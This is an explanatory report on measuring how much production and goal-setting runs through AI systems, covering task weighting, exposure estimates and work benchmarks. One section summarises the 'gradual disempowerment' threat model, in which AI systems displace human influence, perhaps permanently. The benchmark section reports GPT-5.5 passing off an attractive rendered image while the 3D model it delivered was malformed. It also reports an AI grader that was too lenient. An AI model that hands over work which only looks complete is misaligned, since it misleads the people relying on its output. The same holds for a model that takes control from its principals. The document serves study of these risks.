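# Measuring how much economic production and goal-setting runs through AI systems

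## What the two shares are and why people want them

The first share measures how much of the work of making goods and providing services passes through AI systems. The second measures how many of the decisions about what to produce, and for whom, AI systems make or shape. "AI does a tenth of the work" is a claim about the first share, and "AI decides a tenth of what gets done" is a claim about the second. The two claims sound alike, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

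AI's share of production can be high while its share of goal-setting is low, or the reverse. A self-driving car does all the driving, but its passenger chooses where it goes. When dispatch software tells a human driver where to go, the software sets the destination and does none of the driving.

The *production share* is the part of an economy's or a firm's work that runs through AI systems, under a stated rule for what counts. The *end-setting share* is the part of decisions about goals that AI systems make or shape, also under a stated rule. Each decision is weighted by what it governs, because a board's choice to leave a market governs far more than a clerk's choice of which invoice to chase first. Neither share can be calculated until someone sets the rule. For example, if a lawyer spends an hour drafting a contract with an AI system's help, one rule counts the whole hour and another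 counts only the passages the system wrote.

An *end* is what an activity is for, and a *means* is a way of reaching it. A chauffeur makes dozens of decisions on every trip, such as which lane to take and when to brake, but they are all about means. The airport is the end of the drive but only a means to a meeting in another city, so anyone estimating the share has to say at which level they separate ends from means. They also have to distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the outcome. A passenger who accepts every suggestion from the chauffeur keeps formal authority but has lost real authority.

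### Tasks, hours and pay

Most attempts to measure the production share start from task-based economics, which treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks. An accountant prepares tax returns, answers clients and checks ledgers, and a new technology may transform one of these tasks without affecting the others. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard framework for studying technology and work. In this framework, technology changes the time or cost of each task, and those changes add up to an effect on the occupation.

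For the United States, the list of tasks usually comes from O*NET, an occupational database that the Department of Labor sponsors. It has data on 923 occupations and more than 19,000 task statements. O*NET's *What's New?* page describes ratings of each task's importance, relevance and frequency. Researchers still have to estimate the hours spent on each task, because a weekly task may take ten minutes or two days.

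The unit of the count is the *task-hour*, which is one hour of human working time spent on a task, or one hour of the time a human would have needed to do it. The second part of the definition allows the count to include work done by AI. If an AI system takes forty seconds to draft a contract that would have taken a lawyer three hours, it has done three task-hours of drafting.

Adding up task-hours treats an hour of surgery and an hour of filing as equal. To avoid that, economists use *wage weighting*, which counts each task-hour in proportion to the hourly pay of the people who do it. In a competitive market, pay approximates what an hour of work adds to output. Employers buy more hours of work until another hour would add only as much as it costs, and if a worker's hour adds much more than the wage, rival employers bid the wage up. The approximation can fail, for instance where one employer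 dominates a town and can pay people less than their work adds.

The choice of weights can change the answer a lot. Suppose a clinic uses 100 hours of filing at $20 an hour and 100 hours of surgery at $180, and AI takes over all of the filing. AI now does half of the work measured by hours, but only a tenth measured by wages, because filing made up $2,000 of the clinic's $20,000 *wage bill*, the total pay for a set of workers. Using mean or median wages also makes a difference. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) prices the output of AI systems at the wages of people in the same occupations, and its estimate of the value produced per unit of energy is higher with mean wages than with median wages, with the hours saved held fixed.

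Pay is only part of what an economy produces. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) defines *value added* as gross output, roughly an industry's sales, minus the goods and services used up in producing it. The value added of all producers sums to GDP, apart from taxes and subsidies on products. An archived BEA guide splits value added into employees' compensation, operating surplus (what remains for the owners of capital) and taxes on production less subsidies. *Labour's share of income* is the fraction of value added that goes to compensation. For example, a bakery that sells $1 million of bread and buys $400,000 of flour, energy and services has a value added of $600,000. If it pays its staff $360,000, labour's share is 60%. Tasks that account for a tenth of the bakery's wage bill are then worth $36,000 in pay, or 6% of its value added. A tenth of the work, measured by pay, is therefore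 less than a tenth of the economy, even before considering whether AI does the tasks more cheaply or better.

### What people would do with the numbers

Growth forecasters want to know the production share because the gain from a technology depends on both how much work it is used for and how much it saves on each task. A tool that halves the cost of a task does little for GDP if the task makes up a thousandth of the wage bill.

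People who follow the labour market want the figure broken down by occupation, to see which jobs are changing and how fast, but a careless count can mislead them. Exposure to AI is a judgement that AI could do a task or speed it up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured exposure by working time instead of by number of tasks, 11 of the 25 entries on the widely reported list of most exposed occupations changed, and the top of the list shifted from clerical work toward analytical roles. A retraining programme based on the older list would have targeted some of the wrong people.

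Neither of these uses needs the end-setting share. The case for measuring that share comes mostly from an argument about power, which Jan Kulveit and his co-authors published in 2025 under the name "gradual disempowerment". *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026) treats their paper as central to a literature that goes back at least to 2019.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

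The core idea is that institutions have served people partly because they needed people's work and choices. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, breaks the argument into six claims, which run roughly as follows:

1. Economies and governments serve human interests tolerably well. They also produce wars and pollution, but over the long run people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived.
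2. Several forces keep them doing so: votes, consumer spending, and the fact that these systems cannot run without human labour and thinking.
3. As AI systems supply more of the labour and thinking, that last force weakens, and the systems serve people less well.
4. AI systems may win key roles from people partly because they pursue the directions they receive more ruthlessly, which makes the drift worse.
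5. Drift in one system spreads to others. Powerful companies, for example, have long influenced governments.
6. People lose influence by degrees, perhaps permanently. At the extreme, they die out.

Competition drives each step, so none requires an AI system that schemes or seeks power. A financial firm that adopts AI trading beats its rivals, so the rivals adopt it too, and nobody involved experiences this as a loss of control. In 80,000 Hours' account, the loss becomes apparent later, when a board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price collapses because the systems had the better strategy, or when officials find they no longer understand the software behind key services well enough to change it.

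The argument is that a rising production share will eventually cause the end-setting share to rise too. Most of the disagreement is about that causal link, and people on both sides can accept that AI will do most of the work.

The strongest reply is that owners, voters and consumers can keep control without doing the work. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Tom Davidson, 2025), a set of notes he labels very rough, makes most of this argument. Even if human labour becomes worthless, people still own the capital, and if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to people as capital income. If AI systems do earn wages, people can easily make more of them, which pushes those wages toward subsistence, and governments can tax whatever is left. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money still choose what to pay for. The few dozen people who run the leading states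 and AI companies hold formal power, can ask truthful AI advisers whether they are about to lose it, and are few enough to coordinate.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a corporate form for AI agents under which AIs might come to control a large part of the economy. It answers the worry about power by arguing that people will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. More generally, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives and the rules. It defines permanent disempowerment as requiring both a loss of influence and the lasting absence of any realistic way to win it back, so dependence on AI is not enough.

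The part of the reply about owners has drawn the most detailed criticism, some of it older than Kulveit's paper. Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, points to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and ran the state when the Industrial Revolution began, but lost its dominance within a century or two. The new wealth came from factories and railways, and most of it went to newcomers. Millidge argues that if incumbents capture a fraction *r* of the new value in each round of growth, their share of the economy tends toward *r*ⁿ after *n* rounds. At *r* = 0.99, their share falls to half in about 69 rounds. At *r* = 0.5, which Millidge thinks is probably generous to incumbents, it is about 3% after five. He adds that owners have little control over managers even now, because managers know the business and a shareholder with a stake in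 hundreds of companies does not.

The dilution argument, however, requires new owners to receive the value that existing owners lose. The industrialists were people who could own factories, but AI systems own nothing by default. Davidson sees no competitive pressure to change that, since an owner can let AI systems make money without giving them any of it. If AI systems cannot hold assets, the value that today's owners lose goes to other people. This objection doesn't apply to Millidge's point about managers, which matters more for the end-setting share because it concerns who chooses what a company does rather than who collects the dividend.

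The consumers' part looks weaker. Consumers steer production through their spending only to the extent that their wants are their own, and 80,000 Hours describes media companies using AI to make ever more addictive content that reshapes those wants. Davidson replies that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and others will copy those who flourish, though he concedes that this argument is not conclusive. Voters may keep the right to vote but lose much of the influence it gives them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) observes that as central systems exclude people, people have fewer ways to influence those systems. Davidson himself grants that a state that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to look after them.

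He therefore expects power to concentrate in a small group of people rather than everyone keeping control. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI (AI that reliably serves the people it works for) is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives a reason to take the concentration seriously: unequal ownership of an asset drives income inequality only if the asset earns a large part of all income, and capital would earn nearly all income in a world without wages.

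Davidson expects a world in which a few people set the ends and AI systems carry them out. The end-setting share would stay near zero in that world, even though almost everyone had lost their say. A low share would therefore be evidence against control by AI, but it would not show that control is widely spread among people.

A high figure isn't bad news in itself, either. Davidson thinks not handing control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because human decision-makers are so flawed. Collins worries about the endpoint, but also points to a large body of research since the 1950s showing that statistical prediction beat human judgement in some domains. That research supports handing over much of the work on means. It is much less relevant to ends, because a more accurate forecast of which patients will relapse does not settle how much a hospital should spend on them.

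### What exists now

No statistical office publishes either share. The nearest official figures record whether firms use AI. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) reports, from the US Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey, that about 3.2% of firms used AI in production in 2016–2018, and that those firms employed 12.6% of workers. These figures are old, and neither measures a share of work, because a firm with one team using AI counts in full, as do all its employees. The same volume lists the task view of production among the gaps in economic measurement, and warns that the official mapping of tasks to occupations changes slowly. A private website, *Tracking AI Influence*, gathers indicators of AI's influence on economic, cultural and social systems. Its stated concern is gradual disempowerment.

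Anyone who wants the two shares therefore has to estimate them. The production share requires deciding what counts as work that runs through AI, weighting tasks by hours and wages, estimating AI's part from surveys and usage records, and converting the share of tasks into a share of value. The end-setting share requires deciding what counts as setting an end, then estimating how much of it AI systems do. Both estimates need to be adjusted for the kind of work and checked against outside evidence.

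## Deciding what counts as work that runs through AI

The production share comes from a short formula:

production share = Σ (workers × hours × wage × time share × AI's part) ÷ total wage bill

The sum includes every task in every occupation. The *time share* is the fraction of an occupation's working time spent on one task, and AI's part is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose ten clerks work 40 hours a week at $25 an hour and spend 30% of that time entering data. If AI's part of data entry is one half, data entry adds 10 × 40 × $25 × 0.3 × 0.5 = $1,500 to the sum.

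Statistical offices publish headcounts, hours and wages. The share of working time that each task takes is harder to get, but an observer could in principle measure it with a stopwatch. Timing tasks isn't enough to determine AI's share of the work, because that depends on what counts as AI having a part in a task. Two people can agree on everything that happens in an office, yet one may put AI's share of its work at 67% and the other at 10%.

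### Five counts of one office

A hypothetical insurance office employs 10 clerks at $25 an hour and 5 analysts at $60, all working 40 hours a week. The clerks cost $10,000 a week and the analysts $12,000, for a total of $22,000. Without AI, the week's work would take all 600 staff hours. The office pays $300 a week for an AI system and has not cut anyone's hours since buying it.

| Count | What goes into it | Clerk hours | Analyst hours | Value | Share |
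| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Potential | Work that AI could do | 300 | 120 | $14,700 | 67% |
| Use | Work during which someone uses AI | 200 | 80 | $9,800 | 45% |
| Completion | Work that AI carries out from start to finish | 60 | 40 | $3,900 | 18% |
| Net | Completed work minus human checking and repair | 40 | 20 | $2,200 | 10% |
| Payment | What the office pays for the AI | – | – | $300 | 1.3% of wages plus AI cost |

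The potential count measures exposure. An office that had never bought any AI would get the same 67%, so this figure is at best a ceiling on the production share.

The use count includes assisted hours, along with whatever the person does during them. The completion count is stricter and includes only work where a person does no more than approve the result. Its 60 clerk hours are human-equivalent hours, meaning the time clerks would have needed to do the work.

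Clerks spend 20 hours checking and repairing those 60 hours of work, and analysts spend 20 hours doing the same for their 40. Subtracting this time gives the net count. The net count can be negative because fixing a bad draft sometimes takes longer than starting over, and the completion count would not show this.

The payment count differs from the others because it can fall while AI takes on more work. The office pays $300 for $2,200 of net work. If the supplier halved its price, the payment share would drop to 0.7%, even though the AI would be doing exactly the same work. The payment count is useful for finding out how much money goes to AI companies, but it is a badly misleading measure of AI's role in production.

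The denominator has to include the value of all the work, whether people or AI do it, so it should add actual wages to what people would have earned for any work that has left the payroll. With actual wages alone, the share would change when the office cut staff hours, even if the AI did the same work. If the office cut the 60 hours that the AI saves on balance, its payroll would fall to $19,800, and the same $2,200 of work would be 11% of the wage bill. If AI took over everything, the payroll would be zero and the share undefined.

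The right count depends on the claim being made. A growth forecaster needs the net count, because it tracks the labour that AI saves. Someone worried about people becoming dispensable needs both the completion and net counts, because the gap between them is the work for which AI still needs people. The use count supports the claim that nearly half of the office's work runs through AI, but not that AI does nearly half of the work.

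### What AI could do

Most published figures are potential counts, because these don't require data on actual use. The usual starting point is a 2023 paper by Eloundou and co-authors, who asked whether AI could cut the time a worker spends on a task by at least half. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) cites the 2023 paper's best-known estimate, that roughly 80% of the US workforce could see at least 10% of their tasks affected. The 80% is a share of workers, though it is easy to misread as a share of work. If AI affected exactly a tenth of those workers' tasks and no other tasks, it would affect about 8% of all tasks.

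Eloundou and co-authors also sorted tasks by how much of each one AI could complete at high quality: none, up to half, 50–90%, 90–99%, or all of it. Arnon used these categories in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. He counted tasks in the two lowest categories as 0% exposed to AI and tasks in the others as 70%, 95% and 100% exposed. He then averaged over the tasks in each occupation, weighted occupations by their total pay, and found that 40% of US labour income is exposed.

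The economist Daron Acemoglu had used the same ratings and arrived at about 20%. Arnon attributes the difference to scoring. For convenience, Eloundou and co-authors had assigned evenly spaced scores (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) to their five categories. Acemoglu read a score of 0.5 as "AI could do half of this task" and so left out the 50–90% category. He also gave tasks in the 90–99% category a weight of 0.75, where Arnon gives them 0.95. If Arnon adds the category below half, at a weight of 0.25, his figure rises to 48%, so the same ratings of what AI can do produce estimates from 20% to 48%.

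Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *The Iceberg Index*, started from existing AI tools instead of ratings. They catalogued more than 13,000 tools and had language models infer which occupational skills each one can perform, with people reviewing the results. They counted a skill as automatable if a language model can use an existing tool for the relevant tasks. They then weighted skills by their importance in each occupation, and occupations by employment and pay, and estimated that automatable skills account for 11.7% of US wage value, or about $1.2 trillion.

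Chopra and colleagues describe their 11.7% figure both as conservative, because it covers only tools ready for deployment, and as an upper bound, because it assumes that a skill shown in one occupation carries over to others. Both descriptions are reasonable, but the first suggests the figure may be too low and the second that it may be too high, so it is hard to say which way it errs. They present their other headline figure, 2.2%, as the visible tip of AI adoption, but it also measures exposure, restricted to computing and technology occupations, rather than how much those workers use AI.

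A single exposure score mixes several obstacles to using AI. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga separate three of them: how much reasoning a task takes, what physical action it needs, and whether laws or professional standards restrict AI. They also split up compound tasks, so "Diagnose and repair heating systems" becomes a diagnosis, which takes hard reasoning but is purely digital, and a repair, which takes little reasoning but must be done by hand in an awkward space. They use language models to classify 23,850 such pieces and find that 40.2% of economy-weighted US labour time is within AI's reach on all three counts. Professional standards, statutes and requirements for a human moral agent block another 19.6%.

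Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's 40.2% does not confirm Arnon's 40%, because Arnon makes no deduction for rules and the two use different cut-offs for what AI can do. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga set theirs at tasks that need contextual judgement and treat expert synthesis as beyond AI, although they say results on research mathematics already fit expert-level capability. A cut-off like this has to be moved whenever the models improve, which changes the estimate.

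#### Physical work and cost

Most of these estimates cover only work on a computer. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) adds machines that sense and act by themselves. It finds that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, which make up 34% of working hours, though mostly in limited settings. Robots and language models together reach about 80% of job tasks by working time. But robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at the past rate, Anthropic expects that share to reach 10% in 40 years.

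Accounting for cost lowers the figures for software as well. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) studied computer vision, or AI that interprets images, in 420 tasks across 263 occupations. For a firm building its own system, automation pays for itself on only about 11% of the wages paid for those tasks. The proportion rises substantially if many firms share one system and split the cost of developing it. Arnon makes a similar adjustment, assuming that 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating, which lowers his figure from 40% to just under 10% of GDP.

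Li and colleagues also give a reason to expect AI's share of a task to fall between 0 and 1. Getting a vision system to good accuracy may be cheap, but the last few points of accuracy cost far more than the earlier ones. A firm that minimises its costs will therefore often stop partway and keep people for the remaining cases. Li and colleagues estimate that most of the labour firms save comes from such partial automation. A yes-or-no rating would misstate AI's share of those tasks.

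### Tests on paid work

A few research groups have given AI systems work that someone was paid for and compared the results with what professionals produced. This is closer to counting completed work than scoring exposure is.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work, and each takes an expert 7 hours on average. The paper prices each task at its estimated hours times the occupation's median wage, the same weighting as in the formula above. Experts then compared AI and human work on 220 of the tasks without being told which was which. They rated 47.6% of the work by the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human work. Anthropic has since released several generations of stronger models, so this figure is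 a historical baseline.

A score like this must be corrected for checking time before it becomes a net count. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who asks the model for a draft, reviews it, and does the task alone if no draft is good enough. For a single try, let *H* be the hours the expert would need alone, *r* the hours of review, and *p* the chance that the draft is acceptable. The expected time is *r* + (1 − *p*)*H* hours, which saves a fraction *p* − *r*/*H* of the original time. If *H* is 7 hours, *p* is 0.476 and *r* is one hour, the saving is 33%. The one-hour review time is a guess, though the graders did take over an hour per comparison. With the same *H* and *r*, the expert would expect to lose time by trying the model if *p* were below 14%.

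This calculation assumes the expert always recognises good work. In the study, two experts judging the same comparison agreed only 71% of the time. The harm from a wrong figure that gets past review can also far outweigh the hours it would have taken to prevent the error.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses larger jobs. It consists of 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork that took people 28.9 hours on average (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). Reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system passed on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark appeared in October 2025. By July 2026, the record was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On 10 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the leaderboard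 with 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%), according to a Dutch news article, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026).

Even 41.3% can't go into the formula as AI's share of remote work, because it is a percentage of projects. The average project in the set was worth $633 and the median $200, so a system that passed mostly on the cheap ones would account for much less than 41% of the pay. Scale Labs also reports the dollar value of the projects that each system completes, which is better for wage weighting. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as human completion time rose, so it isn't safe to assume that AI does the short jobs and leaves the long ones.

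Failed attempts also raise the cost of each accepted project. The Center for AI Safety allowed Claude Fable 5, the July leader, up to $150 per project. If every attempt had used the full budget, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the freelancers' average price. With the same budget and a success rate of 41.3%, each would cost about $360. Neither figure includes the time spent checking which work is acceptable.

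That sorting is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it on older models until its overall pass rate matched that of human reviewers. On newer models it was far too lenient, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human reviewers had passed 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model was malformed, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the 3D file. Estimates of AI-completed work that rely on an AI grader will probably have a similar bias, at least until someone checks the grader against human reviewers on the same models.

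All of these tests give the system a well-defined job. GDPval leaves out work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or conversations with other people, and systems score lower on it when the prompt contains less of the context. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical labour, contact with clients and projects that take a long time to evaluate. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that high scores on such tests would correlate with real usefulness but would not show that AI can do a digital profession from end to end.

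Their employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, has since tested models on its own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, which requires them to gather context and use tools as the staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a list of requirements. In a later round, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. A score of 65% can overstate how much of the work is done, because if the unmet requirements include one that makes a chart usable, someone may have to redo most of the chart.

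### When one request covers several steps

AI systems increasingly do several tasks in a row. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps. In their example, a data scientist defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. With AI, the data scientist still defines the question and presents the report by hand, but asks for the report in a single request. The AI finds the data, runs the analysis and writes the draft, and the data scientist looks only at the draft. Demirer and colleagues call the consecutive steps done by the AI an *AI chain*.

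Suppose the five steps would take a person 2, 8, 10, 6 and 4 hours. Someone who counts step by step finds that AI did 24 of the 30 hours of work, or 80%. Someone who sees only the request, "draft the report", may match it to the drafting step and credit AI with 6 hours, or 20%. A third person could ask the data scientist for a list of current tasks, hear "define the question, get the report done, present it", and conclude that AI is involved in one of the three tasks.

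Demirer and colleagues count a step as automated only if nobody looks at its output before the next step begins. By that definition, AI automated 18 hours, and the drafting step is "augmented" because a person evaluates the draft. If the data scientist only approves the draft, the completion count used here would include all 24 hours.

Firms build chains of AI steps because checking takes about as long however many steps come before it. In a simplified version of the model, the AI succeeds at each of three steps with probability *q*, a check takes *v* hours, and the AI tries again after every failure. Checking each step separately takes 3*v*/*q* hours on average. Checking only the end takes *v*/*q*³, because all three steps have to succeed on the same try. The chain needs less checking time when *q*² is greater than 1/3, or *q* is above about 58%. At 95% reliability, the chain needs 1.2*v*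 hours of checking, compared with 3.2*v* for separate checks. At 50%, it needs 8*v*, compared with 6*v*.

A small improvement in reliability around that threshold can change how a firm organises the whole sequence, so AI's measured share can jump without a jump in any single capability. A chain of AI steps can also include one that the person does better. The data scientist may be good at finding data, but doing it by hand would interrupt the sequence.

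The position of a task in the workflow therefore affects how much of it AI does. A teacher preparing a lecture does the research, examples and slides one after another, so they can delegate all three to AI and check the result once. In tutoring, similar activities alternate with questions to the student. Demirer and colleagues tested this theory with ratings of exposure to AI, records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, and workflow orders that a GPT model generated for each occupation. Steps done by AI tended to be adjacent. Among occupations with equal exposure, those whose exposed steps were more scattered had a lower share of steps done by AI. The evidence is consistent with the theory, but it relies on generated workflows rather than observed ones.

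For the production share, counting by step is the better rule. It includes work the data scientist no longer sees, and the net count deducts the one check that took place. If that check takes 2 hours, AI's net part is 22 hours of the 30. The rule needs a list of steps from a fixed date, because firms redraw jobs around the chains. Once "finding the data" is dropped from the job description, an updated task list would show AI doing less of the data scientist's work, even though AI had taken over that step completely.

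### Where the boundary goes

Older software already does a lot of work that people once did. A spreadsheet recalculates in an instant what used to take a room of clerks a week. If such software counted as AI, the share of production running through AI would have been high decades ago. Some catalogues of AI tools blur the line between the two. Chopra and colleagues include workflow systems from Zapier, a platform that passes data between programs, because a language model can operate them. Anthropic's definition of a robot as an autonomous machine that senses and acts covers both machines that learned their behaviour and machines that follow rules an engineer wrote.

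A workable rule is to count systems that learned the task from data, and to measure their work by the time a person would need with the ordinary software of the day. If an AI system now sets up a spreadsheet calculation that used to take a clerk five minutes to set up, those five minutes count as AI work, and the arithmetic still counts as the spreadsheet's. The learning criterion includes the computer vision that Li and colleagues study, along with older machine learning such as spam filters. Leaving those out would limit the share to language models, a narrower subject. But studies should report them separately, because otherwise a study that includes them will seem to show a sudden rise over one that doesn't.

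AI inside other products is harder to detect than to classify. If the insurance office buys claims software that estimates damage from photographs, AI is doing part of the assessors' work, whether or not they know it. That work counts at the office, where the task is done. The hours that AI saved the programmers who wrote the software belong to the software company's wage bill and should not be added to the office's count. Each task-hour should appear only once in a national total. The payment count works poorly here because the price of the AI is bundled into the software licence.

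AI also does work that nobody would have paid a person to do. If the office has its AI read through old claims for unusual patterns, a job that would have taken clerks 10,000 hours, that is $250,000 of human-equivalent work at $25 an hour. Adding it to both the numerator and the denominator would raise the week's completion count from 18% to 93%, even though the office's ordinary business had not changed. The main count should therefore include only work that people were doing or that someone would have bought at human wages. If the office used to audit one claim in ten and now audits them all, the main count should include that tenth, and the rest should go on a separate line. That line is worth publishing because the extra audits may be valuable, though their value has to be measured by output rather than hours. It is also worth publishing because the test gets harder to apply with time,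 since nobody will know what people would have paid for a human auditor twenty years after the last one left.

The main count excludes unpaid work because the denominator is total wages. Planning a family's meals with a chatbot adds nothing to wages, so including those hours in the numerator alone would inflate the share. A researcher who wants to cover housework and care can do so in a separate account that values all such hours, with and without AI, at what it would cost to hire someone.

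Self-employed people do paid work but don't appear in most wage data. The US wage survey that Chopra and colleagues use covers about 134 million wage and salary workers, while their model of the workforce has 151 million people. The numerator and denominator should both include freelancers' work, valued at the going rate for their occupation. Both should also include work that moves from a paid professional to a customer using an AI system. If a household used to pay an accountant for its tax return and now has an AI prepare it, the accountant's hours count as work taken over by AI. They don't count if the household always did its own return, because no paid work has moved to AI.

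## Weighting tasks by hours and wages

Official figures for headcount, hours and wages are reported only by occupation. Dividing them among tasks requires the share of working time each task takes, which no public dataset records.

O*NET comes closest to measuring how much time workers spend on each task. It asks them how often they do each one, on a seven-point scale from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more", but its *Task Ratings* file, which covers 911 occupations, has no ratings of how long a task takes. The American Time Use Survey records how long people spend on different activities, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that these are too coarse to distinguish single work tasks. For example, it can show that an accountant worked for eight hours, but not how many of those hours went on tax returns.

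### The weights in use

The simplest option is to weight all tasks equally, so an occupation in which AI does 5 of 20 tasks scores 25%. Eloundou and co-authors gave tasks that O*NET labels "core" a weight of 1 and "supplemental" tasks 0.5. A task is core if at least 67% of workers say it is relevant to their job and they rate its importance at 3 out of 5 or higher. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that core tasks take 0.38 hours a day on average and supplemental tasks 0.25, but that the distinction explains only 1.3% of the variation in hours.

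Other researchers weight tasks by importance. Barbers rate both cutting hair and sterilising instruments as highly important, but they spend far more of the day cutting hair. A professor may spend hours on unimportant email.

Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, weight tasks by how often workers do them. They convert each survey answer into a number of times per year: 2,080 for "hourly or more", 780 for "several times daily", 260 for "daily", and so on down to 1. They average these numbers over all workers in the occupation, counting those who never do the task as zero, and divide by the occupation's total across all tasks. The result equals the task's share of working time if doing any task once takes the same amount of time. *Who Counts as Exposed* (2026), an index of occupational exposure to AI, uses these shares as its time weights.

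The assumption of equal durations is clearly false. Bouquet and Sheffi tested how much this matters by supposing that non-routine tasks take longer than routine ones. If they take twice as long, the original shares still explain 86% of the variation in the adjusted shares. If they take five times as long, the original shares explain 56%. The argument for the method is that task frequencies range from 1 to 2,080 times a year, while durations are unlikely to differ by more than a factor of ten.

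That defence isn't very convincing. Answering a phone call takes five minutes and preparing an annual budget can take two weeks, a ratio of almost a thousand. The test also gives every non-routine task the same multiplier, so it leaves out differences among them. Long tasks are nearly always infrequent, because nobody can do a three-hour task every hour, so frequency weights systematically understate them. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their shares may give too little weight to rare, long stretches of "deep work".

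Pay also offers some indirect support for the frequency weights. Under these weights, occupations that concentrate on a few tasks pay about 6% more for each standard deviation of concentration. Weights built from importance, relevance or the core label show no such premium. If specialists earn more, as one would expect, the frequency weights capture something real that the other weights miss, though it may not be time.

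In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) asked a language model directly how much time workers spend on each task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say the only check on these time shares was whether differently worded prompts gave consistent answers. They asked a model how long each task takes to do once and multiplied the answers by O*NET's task frequencies, but the total was more hours than people work. Scaling the answers down to fit would remove the contradiction but wouldn't make any of them more accurate.

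### Frequency times duration

The method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues settled on asks less of the language model. It only has to judge which of two tasks takes longer, and arithmetic does the rest. For each occupation, the method has four steps:

1. Convert O*NET's frequency answers into instances per day. "Hourly or more" becomes 7, "several times daily" 2, and "daily" 1. Rarer tasks get fractions that depend on how many hours and weeks people in the occupation work, and "never" is 0. If half of workers do a task daily and half never do it, its frequency is 0.5.
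2. Ask a language model (GPT-5.2), for every pair of tasks, which one takes longer to do once. Throw out answers of "same" and "can't tell", and any answer to which the model gives a probability below 70%. Then rank the tasks with Copeland's method, a voting rule that ranks candidates by their wins in head-to-head contests.
3. Set a budget of 7 hours a day for all the tasks together. The remaining hour of a standard 8-hour day covers breaks and work that O*NET doesn't list.
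4. Solve for the durations with a linear program, which finds the best values of a set of unknowns subject to linear constraints.

If *f* is a task's frequency and *w* its duration, the program is:

maximise *w*(longest task) − *w*(shortest task)

subject to Σ *f* × *w* = 7, and *w*(task) ≥ *w*(next shorter task) + *ε*

Durations cannot be negative, and *ε* is a minimum gap between neighbours in the ranking. A task's time share is then *f* × *w* ÷ 7.

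Consider a hypothetical analyst with three tasks, whose true durations someone has measured:

| Task | Times a day | Hours each time | Hours a day | Time share | Share by frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer a query | 7 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 25% | 76% |
| Assess a claim | 2 | 2 | 4 | 57% | 22% |
| Write the weekly report | 0.2 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 18% | 2% |

If AI took over only the weekly report, it would be doing 18% of the analyst's work, but weighting tasks by frequency would give a figure of 2%.

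The frequencies, the ranking and the 7-hour budget do not determine these shares without the measured durations. Durations of 0.5, 1.25 and 5 hours keep the same order and also fill 7 hours, but they give shares of 50%, 36% and 14%. With a minimum gap of one hour, the linear program would set the durations to 0, 1 and 25 hours, because it maximizes the difference between the longest and shortest durations. The report's share would then be 71%. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried a second objective that makes the time shares as even as the constraints allow, which gives 31%, 38% and 31% in this example.

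Real occupations leave less freedom because they have more tasks, and the minimum gaps add up. Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks, each done once a day. If neighbours in the ranking must differ by at least 2 minutes, the shortest possible day is 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 38 minutes, or 6.3 hours, and only 40 minutes remain to distribute freely. With a gap of 3 minutes, the tasks need at least 9.5 hours, so there is no solution. For 64% of occupations, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to drop the ranking constraint for at least one task, starting with the shortest, before the program had a solution.

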